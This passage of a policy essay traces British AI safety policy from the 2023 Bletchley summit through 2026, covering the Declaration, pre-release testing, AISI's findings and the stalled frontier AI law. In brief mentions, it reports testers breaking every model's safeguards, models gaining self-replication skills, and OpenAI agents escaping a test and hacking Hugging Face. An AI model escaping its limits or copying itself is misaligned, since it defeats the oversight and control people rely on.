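The Declaration was probably left vague in part to get so many governments to agree to it. Ministers told the Commons on 9 November that some people had expected many of the countries at Bletchley to reject a declaration, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Yet the United States, China, India and the EU all accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm and that its makers might be unable to control it.

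### The Declaration beside the two warnings

The Declaration does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "pause". Unlike the extinction statement, it does not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war. Its strongest word is "catastrophic", which appears once. A catastrophe can be very large without causing extinction, so a government could sign the Declaration without accepting the central claim of the extinction statement, which Sunak had read out six days earlier.

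The Declaration is closer to some of the pause letter's milder requests, such as testing by outsiders and public research on safety. It omits the letter's main demand, for a pause, and its requests for watermarking, liability for harm and tracking of computing power. The governments mention accelerating investment in AI only as a reason to study the risks faster.

Two of the missing words appear in the notes from the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight round tables, including one on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. Its summary of that session says that current models pose no existential risk, but that there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones. The claim about future models repeats a sentence from the Government Office for Science's paper almost word for word, so British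 officials probably supplied it. The summary omits the paper's next sentence, which said that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

The same summary suggests that governments might need to restrict parts of frontier AI development more tightly in the near term, or "potentially even" pause them. In April two British departments had answered questions about a pause without discussing its merits. Now the government was publishing a document that included a pause as a possible policy, though it did so as host of the summit and said the summaries were not British policy. The idea was also less definite than in the pause letter, with no date or threshold, and its value would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it.

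In another session, participants used "existential" in a different sense. The round table on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The word therefore appears in the summit's papers on both sides of the argument about which risks matter most.

### How many signed

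The official list has 28 countries and the European Union, which makes 29 signatories if the EU counts as one. The UK government (2023) gave the number of countries correctly in its press release on the day. Other counts differ for several reasons:

- UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, has "28 governments", which leaves out either the EU or one of the countries.
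- Perrigo reported delegates from 27 governments. The guest list also has 27, but it leaves out the British hosts. It includes New Zealand, which is not among the original signatories, and lacks Chile, which is.
- A list of the countries at Bletchley from the following day adds Mexico, which is not on the Declaration.
- New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so there are now 29 countries and the EU.

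Sunak said that every nation represented at the summit had signed the Declaration. This is hard to reconcile with the second day's list, unless Mexico's representatives arrived after the others had agreed the text.

### The agreement on testing

On 2 November a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed a plan for testing new models. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part. Sunak described the governments as "like-minded".

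In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accept that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, including tests for dangers to national security and society. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models developed in their own countries. They plan to invest in their ability to do so, work towards common methods and standards, and, if they can do so safely, share results with countries where companies will release the models.

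Most of the ten companies were American, so the wording about models developed in a government's own country gave the main role to the US government. Britain could claim a role because Google DeepMind is based in London. It could also rely on another sentence, which preserves each government's right to protect its citizens from models that companies release in its country.

In this text, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but other accounts of the plan were firmer. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models. Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. The UK government also presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

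Perrigo was more sceptical. Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed from the access that the three labs had promised Britain in June, or say whether governments would receive the models' weights. The Taskforce had by then dropped its request for the weights, so Britain probably would not receive them.

Seven more companies had joined since June, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and so had several other governments. The participants had also accepted that testing was partly a job for the state. But they had not agreed what should happen if a test found something dangerous, so a company could still release the model without breaking the agreement.

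### The scientific report, the companies' policies and the next summits

The countries also supported Sunak's proposal for a scientific report on frontier AI. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it and promised to provide its secretariat, while the other countries would nominate experts to advise him. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio's team would summarise existing research and identify gaps, but would not make recommendations about policy or regulation. Governments that disagreed about regulation could therefore support the report, and Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, could lead it without committing anyone to a pause. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) describes a second edition backed by more than 30 nations.

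A few days before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies, and the government issued its own guide to good practice. One idea under discussion was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks it will test for as its models grow more capable, and what precautions it will take if it finds them.

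Donelan chaired the round table on these policies. According to the summary of her session, improvements are needed within "months, not years", and company policies are a baseline that does not replace "the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Her own government had just declined to rush into regulation. The two positions are compatible if regulation comes later, but the government had given no date for it.

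Participants also raised stronger measures. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Someone suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, which is close to what the pause letter had demanded. Another suggestion was that governments test models early in training as well as before release. The chair's summary does not record who made these proposals or how much support they had. Participants agreed to return to them at a small virtual summit that South Korea would co-host within six months, and at an in-person summit in France about a year later.

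### The American announcements and the cost

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results. On the summit's opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute in a speech in London. Perrigo thought these moves threatened to overshadow Britain's claim to lead. James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, told him that the work was "about sharing", not hoarding.

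The American order showed the limits of Britain's position, because Biden could require information that Sunak could only request. But the American institute also gave Britain's a partner, and Sunak cited both institutes when explaining what made the testing agreement possible. The Americans would probably have acted without the summit, though its date may have influenced when they announced their institute.

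The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the summit, or around £185,000 for each of the roughly 150 attendees, excluding any costs to other departments. Whether the summit was good value for money depends largely on how much it contributed to the later summits and the scientific report, because the government could have founded its institute without holding a summit.

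### Present harms and absent workers

More than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say in how organisations use data, organised the letter. The signatories wrote, in the version the TUC published, that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) makes two main complaints, that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules at a closed event and that ministers were paying too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harms in the "here and now". Computer Weekly noted that human rights groups and academics signed alongside the unions.

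In his October speech, Sunak praised AI for "clamping down on benefit fraudsters". Damini Satija of Amnesty International replied, in the group's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology*, that he was ignoring research showing that such systems discriminate and that organisations often misuse them. This objection was stronger than the general complaint about speculation, because Sunak had presented as a benefit something his critics considered one of the main present harms.

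The government answered that the summit was only one part of a wider discussion. Its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* cites the public consultation on the white paper. Officials had also arranged events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and Clifford and Donelan had answered questions online. Civil society groups attended the summit, one of the round tables dealt with harms to society, and a paragraph near the beginning of the Declaration covered those harms. For poorer countries, Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

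These replies are a better answer to the charge that the government ignored present harms than to the charge that it excluded people. Being consulted beforehand is different from attending the summit, and the business lobby had a seat through techUK while the unions had none. Some attendees were also dissatisfied. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the civil society guests were British or American, and that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

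Kak went further and described "a complete industry capture of this conversation". The companies did have many seats, and they had promised little that would burden them much. But the capture was probably not complete, because the published notes include a possible pause, legal backing for voluntary promises and a presumption that models are dangerous until proved safe.

### Compute limits and a "CERN for AI"

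Other critics thought the summit was doing too little about extinction. On the first day a small group from Pause AI stood outside the gates with placards, calling for a temporary halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. One of them, Gideon Futerman, told Perrigo that polls increasingly showed public support for slowing AI down.

Andrea Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI safety company Conjecture, set out detailed demands before the summit in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025). He wrote it in October 2023, though the current copy has a later date. He welcomed the summit's focus on frontier AI and called it a historic opportunity, but pressed the government for more than it was offering. He quoted the essay on "God-like AI" by Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, several times to support his case.

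Miotti thought the danger came from "scaling", the building of ever larger and more autonomous systems. He wanted only MAGIC, an international consortium he described as a "CERN for AI", to develop the most powerful systems. Developers elsewhere would face two thresholds of computing power. Those below the lower one would notice no change, while those between the two would have to convince a regulator that a system was safe before building it. Nobody outside MAGIC could exceed the upper threshold, which he would initially have set at 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations, in a training run, around the size of ChatGPT by his estimate. This limit was stricter than the pause letter's, which began above GPT-4 and might have ended after six months.

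He also wanted governments to be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model in an emergency, and to practise doing so. One drill he suggested was having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

He thought the companies' safety policies were no substitute, mainly because they put the burden of proof in the wrong place. A company could carry on until a test showed that its model was dangerous, whereas the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show in advance that it is safe. The tests could cover only dangers that someone had thought of, and companies could abandon their policies if they judged that a competitor was behaving more recklessly. He admitted that his alternative had a weakness, which was that experts did not know how to prove that an advanced system was safe. In practice, his rule might have stopped development above the lower threshold until they did. He would probably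 have accepted that result, but Sunak's government would not have.

| What Miotti asked for | What came out of Bletchley |
|---|---|
| All governments acknowledge that frontier AI poses an extinction risk | The Declaration refers to possible "catastrophic" harm; an existential threat appears only in the notes of a round table |
| A global cap on computing power for training | No cap; the notes of one round table mention restrictions or a pause as possibilities |
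| MAGIC, with sole authority to build the most powerful systems | A scientific report, further summits, and national institutes in Britain and the United States |
| Proof of safety before companies build or release dangerous models | Voluntary tests; participants put off discussing the burden of proof |
| Emergency powers to halt training or withdraw a model | No such powers; participants suggested off-switches for AI in critical infrastructure |

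Miotti had said the summit would be "insufficient" if governments endorsed voluntary measures and let scaling continue, "adequate" if they all acknowledged the extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit scaling, and "excellent" if they committed themselves to specific limits. By these standards Bletchley was insufficient. The governments did agree on some common principles, which he had said an insufficient summit would fail to do, but they met neither of his main conditions for an adequate one.

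Miotti cited a YouGov survey of British voters, commissioned by Control AI, to show that his demands were popular. In it, 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and 74 per cent wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. These answers are evidence of worry, but people can favour a watchdog without having considered a worldwide ban on large training runs.

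Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now ran Inflection AI, disagreed with the protesters at the gate. At a press conference, he said he saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size could cause catastrophic harm, and he opposed a pause on the next generation. But he expected models 1,000 times larger within three or four years, and said of a pause that at some point in the next five years "we're going to have to consider that question very seriously".

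Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was much more positive than his colleague's scale would suggest. He told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal" in bringing so many senior people together, and that a summit was where "the groundwork gets laid", not where governments make policy. Miotti had hoped that governments would see a draft treaty at a second summit six months later and that most major AI powers would sign it within a year. South Korea's virtual meeting was due at about the six-month mark, but the governments at Bletchley had not asked anyone to draft a treaty.

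## 2024 to 2026: what lasted and what was reversed

Britain and South Korea held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. It produced no draft treaty, and its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises from sixteen companies. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance, to explain how they would keep their models below them, and not to develop or release a model if they could not. The commitments repeated Bletchley's idea of "responsible capability scaling" but added a deadline, since the companies were to publish their policies before the following summit, in Paris.

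Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The review is by METR, formerly ARC Evals, which was one of the Taskforce's first partners. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the twelve, but at least eight signatories were not. The companies set their own thresholds, and the British government could not penalise a company for ignoring them.

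Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul agreeing to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign it.

### Paris and New Delhi

France held its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Safety was now one of several subjects, alongside jobs, investment, the environment and access to AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety.

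About 60 countries signed the final declaration, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. By that account, Britain found the declaration too weak, which would be consistent with its position at Bletchley. The Americans objected for nearly the opposite reason, that other governments wanted too much regulation. British officials denied that they were following Washington, but ministers badly wanted good relations with the new Trump administration, and both this and their stated objections may have influenced the decision.

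India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and emphasized economic development and poorer countries' access to the technology. The series that Sunak started has continued after his government ended, but without the narrow focus on frontier risks that he fought for. A later Prime Minister chose to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under control through the G20, the group of large economies.

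The scientific report has changed much less. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version for Seoul in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Bengio still chairs it, AISI provides the secretariat, and the remit is the same. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, which is a serious loss because the report mostly covers American models.

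### What AISI tested and found

In its first year, AISI tested the models it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones, according to the AI Security Institute's account of its methods. It published results for five unnamed models in May 2024. Several could answer chemistry and biology questions at an expert level and solve hacking exercises meant for school pupils, but they struggled with exercises for university students. Simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

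By 2025 AISI put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, against the 23 researchers Hogarth had counted in February 2024. In December it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. The main findings were:

- The best models completed about half of the hacking tasks that suit an apprentice, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. One model had managed tasks that usually need ten years' experience.
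- Models gave better advice than PhD-level experts on what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.
- Success in simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.
- Testers could still break the safeguards of every system they examined, but with some it had become much harder. They needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another that came out six months later.

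These results gave officials partial answers to questions they could only speculate about before Bletchley. In 2023 the government had called loss of control hypothetical, and two years later its own staff were measuring some of the abilities involved. However, a model that copies itself in a laboratory exercise would not necessarily try to do so elsewhere, or get past people trying to stop it. AISI also withheld most of the models' names, so the public could not use the figures to compare the labs.

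The hacking results became more alarming in 2026, when two OpenAI tools beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. The government also found £500 million from that autumn's Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This money covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, so it is not AISI's budget, and the government did not break it down.

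### The change of name

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept AISI. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

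AISI's founding plan had included bias among the social effects it listed, and dropping it withdrew much of a concession to the Taskforce's early critics. Other social research continued. The December report has a section on people who use AI for emotional support, which about a third of those surveyed had done in the past year.

Loss of control also remained in the remit, although "security" suggests protection from hostile people more than from the technology itself. In July 2025 AISI started a £15 million fund for alignment research. The research therefore changed less than the name, except on bias. The new name probably made AISI easier to defend to an American administration that disliked the word "safety", and the Americans dropped the word from their own institute's name a few months later.

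### Access without a legal right

AISI still has no legal power to make a company submit a model for testing, and three episodes in 2026 showed how much this matters.

In June President Trump put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users, and the restrictions on British access lasted three weeks. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, by Callum Coleman and the former Treasury adviser Ed Lawrence, says the restrictions applied to AISI too, even though it had been one of the few organisations to examine the earlier Mythos model before release. Coleman and Lawrence conclude that even privileged access depends on politics in Washington.

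Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September Anthropic left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for a new model. Later that month it was reported that AISI would not get new models from either Anthropic or OpenAI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI later tested the two OpenAI tools, and on 3 December a minister told Parliament that it "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But British law still did not stop companies from withholding new models from AISI.

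In the third episode, Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British business, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. White wrote that the redacted passages could help competitors, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to check. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked that day to see the report in confidence and gave the company a week.

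Oliver Ritchie, a self-declared Labour supporter who co-wrote the history of British AI regulation cited throughout, made the fullest case for changing this in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay from the summer of 2026. He compared AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or exits. He wanted a separate regulator to enforce what the companies had already promised in Seoul, including tests before release.

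The usual objection is that companies would stop confiding in AISI if a regulator might use the information against them. Ritchie took this seriously and proposed strict limits on what the two bodies could share, as in financial regulation. He also thought the voluntary system might decay even if no new law was passed. AISI now gives companies a useful free service, but as models become more dangerous, a company that ignored its warnings could face negligence claims. The refusals in September, soon afterwards, fit his prediction, though the companies may have had quite different reasons.

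### The law that did not come

Sunak's ministers moved slightly towards legislation before they lost office. In the white paper, they had called action on foundation models premature. Eleven months later, in their February 2024 response to the consultation on it, they accepted that every country would eventually need laws to deal with AI, once people understood the risks better. They also set out a case for binding duties on the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, but proposed no bill and gave no date.

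Labour went further in its 2024 manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, in which the new government set out its programme, repeated the aim in weaker terms and included no AI bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate within the next year to give the voluntary agreements legal force and make AISI independent of his department.

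By early 2025 ministers were reportedly holding back the AI bill to avoid a clash with the Trump administration. That summer they were discussing a larger bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. By then, the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries over training data had left Parliament with little patience for the subject. Ritchie quotes a Labour minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, describing the policy as regulation "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors", a description that would also fit the March 2023 white paper.

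Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. He abolished DSIT, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over much of its work. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. Burnham also created an "AI Taskforce" under Lord Vallance, to be run by Ollie Ilott, the first director of the 2023 Taskforce. According to Coleman and Lawrence, ministers again took the Vaccine Taskforce as their model, and the new unit will spend some of its effort getting civil servants to use AI. In name, model and purpose, it resembles the growth programme of April 2023 more than the testing team that replaced it. AISI now exists separately, so the new unit does not have to choose between growth and testing.

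Burnham's ministers have not introduced a frontier AI bill. On 8 September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. ControlAI, which had lobbied for limits on computing power before Bletchley, published their letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

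Narayan opposed legislating because he thought Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is not the same as a prohibition. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain, whereas the ones that worried Parliament came from California.

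There is one important exception to this reluctance. In October, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it for frontier models, it could provide the power to compel access that AISI has always lacked. But the bill is not yet law, and No 10's summary of it on 30 November mentions hospitals, energy, water and data centres but no such power. Also in October, AISI assured developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

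On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a general AI law for now. He told the BBC that no single country could pass one, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement before it legislates.

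Reynolds's worry about access is reasonable, since Britain trains none of the leading models outside Google DeepMind. But avoiding a law did not stop Britain from losing access in June because of an American decision, or AISI from losing it in September under a purely voluntary system. The claim that no single country can act is also too strong, because California and the EU have both set rules for the developers of frontier models. Britain lacks their advantages, though, since California is home to the labs and the EU is a market of 450 million people. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is true, though a company could respond by not selling it there.

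### The warnings of 2026

Burnham's government faced new warnings of extinction within weeks of taking office. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were not acting responsibly and that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow development.

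Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, had already asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. In the same letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she objected that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative at Bletchley, had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

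Ministers accepted the warnings more readily than Scully had in April 2023. Narayan told Fortune that countries should "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). At the UN on 22 September, Burnham said, "We've all heard the warnings, which we must heed." He promised to seek global principles and standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Hours earlier, Trump had said there that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Burnham's other AI announcement that evening was a defence partnership with the United States.

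Burnham made his strongest statement on 30 November, before a committee of senior MPs. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems might improve themselves without human direction. He cited a letter dated the previous day from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which he had asked them to publish. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

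Sunak had relied on the authority of the extinction statement's signatories to justify raising the subject. Burnham could instead cite officials who had spent three years testing the models, though he still consulted the companies and spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The guardrails do not include a pause or a limit on computing power, and the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, which Burnham admitted was too long to wait. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for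 the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field. Trump had already rejected something similar.

The government's handling of questions about pausing AI development has hardly changed since April 2023, when the Foreign Office avoided one about a six-month pause. On 30 November 2026, a Conservative MP asked the Foreign Secretary whether he had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, and about proposals to let the US government halt development temporarily. In the reply three days later, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister described regular contact with Washington, AISI's work and the plans for the G20, but did not say whether either subject had come up.

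Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an investor in Anthropic, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds on 6 December and called for a pause in AI training. This time a minister gave a reason for refusing to slow AI down by law. Reynolds said that much of the race was between the United States and China, and that a country with rules but nobody to apply them to would be no better off than one with all the companies and no rules.

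## Other drivers: ChatGPT, advisers, companies, growth and national security

When Burnham warned about AI in November 2026, he could cite officials who had tested the models for three years. Sunak had no such evidence in the spring of 2023, so something else must have persuaded him to put public money into AI safety and hold a summit on it. The two warnings may have done so, but so may ChatGPT, his advisers, the AI companies, Britain's economic and diplomatic ambitions, and national security. Several of these could have influenced him at once, and some of the same people were involved in more than one.

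### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Ministers would have noticed ChatGPT without a letter from scientists. Ritchie and colleagues call its release a watershed and think it strengthened existing doubts about Britain's policy of regulating only the uses of AI. When Baroness Stowell's Lords committee began its inquiry into large language models, she said it had chosen the subject partly because the models had "entered the public consciousness" with ChatGPT, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

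The government's usual advisers seem to have missed the rise of large language models. In *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), Tony Blair, the former Labour Prime Minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, complained that official advice had overlooked these models until "ChatGPT was headline news". They added that even recent AI strategies from the government and Cambridge University had little or nothing on them or on AGI. This was slightly harsh, since the government's 2021 strategy did include a sentence about non-aligned AGI. But the AI Council sent ministers its memo on large language models only in December 2022, after ChatGPT had come out.

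GPT-4 is less likely to have prompted the Taskforce, because OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, the day after the government announced the unit. It probably had more influence on the summit. Clifford later attributed the decision to hold the summit to the sums developers were about to spend on GPT-4's successors. Blair and Hague also used GPT-4 to show how far behind Britain was. On existing plans, the British state would have about as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to share it among many users.

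Foreign governments were reacting to the same advances. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Cuéllar (2023) attributed the delegates' willingness to act at Bletchley to AI's rapid progress.

The problem with this explanation is that governments drew different conclusions from ChatGPT. The European Parliament responded by adding general-purpose AI to the EU's AI Act in June 2023. British ministers cited ChatGPT in March as a reason to build sovereign capability, but by June they were promising to lead the world on safety. ChatGPT can explain why AI had the Prime Minister's attention, but not why the government's position changed between March and June.

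ChatGPT's effect on ministers is also hard to separate from that of the two warnings, which scientists and executives wrote partly in response to the same models. Some of its effect may have come through the people it alarmed. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, and mentions both the extinction statement and the new chatbots.

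### Clifford and Rajkumar

Matt Clifford was involved at nearly every stage. He advised Sunak and Donelan on setting up the Taskforce, became vice-chair of its advisory board, and helped to prepare the summit. He had previously co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company that helps people start technology businesses. Two days before Sunak announced the summit, Clifford warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks in a television interview, so he was almost certainly giving similar warnings in private. But when MPs asked him about the decision, he credited the Prime Minister, as advisers usually do.

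Clifford was interested in AI's economic benefits as well as its dangers. After the 2024 election, the Labour government asked him to find ways for Britain to profit from AI. He produced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Ritchie and colleagues describe as a programme to expand computing infrastructure, training and public-sector use of AI. Since he had also helped to run the Bletchley summit, he probably saw growth and safety as compatible. Sunak expressed the same view in his 2023 speeches.

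Nitarshan Rajkumar, the one frontier AI researcher Hogarth found at DSIT in June 2023, was much less well known. He was senior policy adviser to the Technology Secretary, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. On leaving in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years "creating the AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Summit, AI Research Resource, and more". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) quotes Clifford saying that "few people deserve more credit" for the state's new capacity in AI, and Hogarth saying that he did "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Both had worked with him and knew who had done what, so their praise carries some weight even though farewell messages tend to be generous.

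His dates don't quite match. Two years before August 2024 is the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, but the UK government's first progress report on the Taskforce gives April 2023 as the date he joined DSIT. He may have advised the department's predecessor part-time while still a doctoral student. If so, ministers could have consulted someone who understood these models before the public had heard of them, which would make the failure of the official channels look worse.

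Rajkumar had also worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. There is no evidence that Bengio influenced his advice. But the field was small, and advisers who understood frontier AI in 2023 had often trained or worked beside people who signed the two warnings. The advisers and the warnings are therefore not fully independent explanations for the UK's turn to AI safety.

The influence of advisers can explain how Sunak's interest so quickly became a research team and a summit, but it explains less well why he listened to them. Officials had put catastrophic risk into the 2021 strategy without much effect, and in the winter of 2022–23 the AI Council was advising ministers to build national capability. Sunak could choose between different advice, and by the summer he had sided with the people who were worried about frontier AI.

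### The Blair and Hague report

*A New National Purpose* came out on 13 June 2023. Blair and Hague wrote the foreword, and Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips and two colleagues wrote the report. Phillips had been an adviser in No 10, so he knew how it worked. Blair and Hague's backing also showed Sunak that he could pursue the subject without much risk of a party fight.

Blair and Hague's central proposal was Sentinel, a national laboratory to "test, understand and control" advanced AI. Its staff would study the most capable models and invent tests for them, keeping some tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. They would look for designs that were easier to interpret and control. They would try to judge when superintelligent abilities were within two years, and could "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". Within five years Sentinel was to become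 the "brain" of an international regulator comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Blair and Hague argued that nobody yet knew how to regulate these systems, so research and regulation had to proceed together.

They wanted the Taskforce to look for problems worth solving before it adopted a fixed mission like the Vaccine Taskforce's. They thought £100 million, less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget, was too little. They also suggested discussing international bans on AI with certain abilities, such as deceiving strategically or copying itself like a computer virus.

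| Recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| The Taskforce's leader reports directly to the Prime Minister | Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary |
| More money for the Taskforce, and protection from Treasury processes | The £100 million stayed the same in 2023, and the Treasury applied its usual controls |
| Dissolve the AI Council | The Council seems to have ended by September, when Neil Lawrence was a former member |
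| Create Sentinel | AISI took on the testing and some of the research, but was not a regulator |
| Expand the AI Research Resource from 3,000 specialised chips to 30,000, and reach exascale within a year | Britain had no exascale computer a year later |
| Seek shared principles with all countries, whatever the state of relations | China attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| Set up an AI regulator in the medium term | There was still none in December 2026 |

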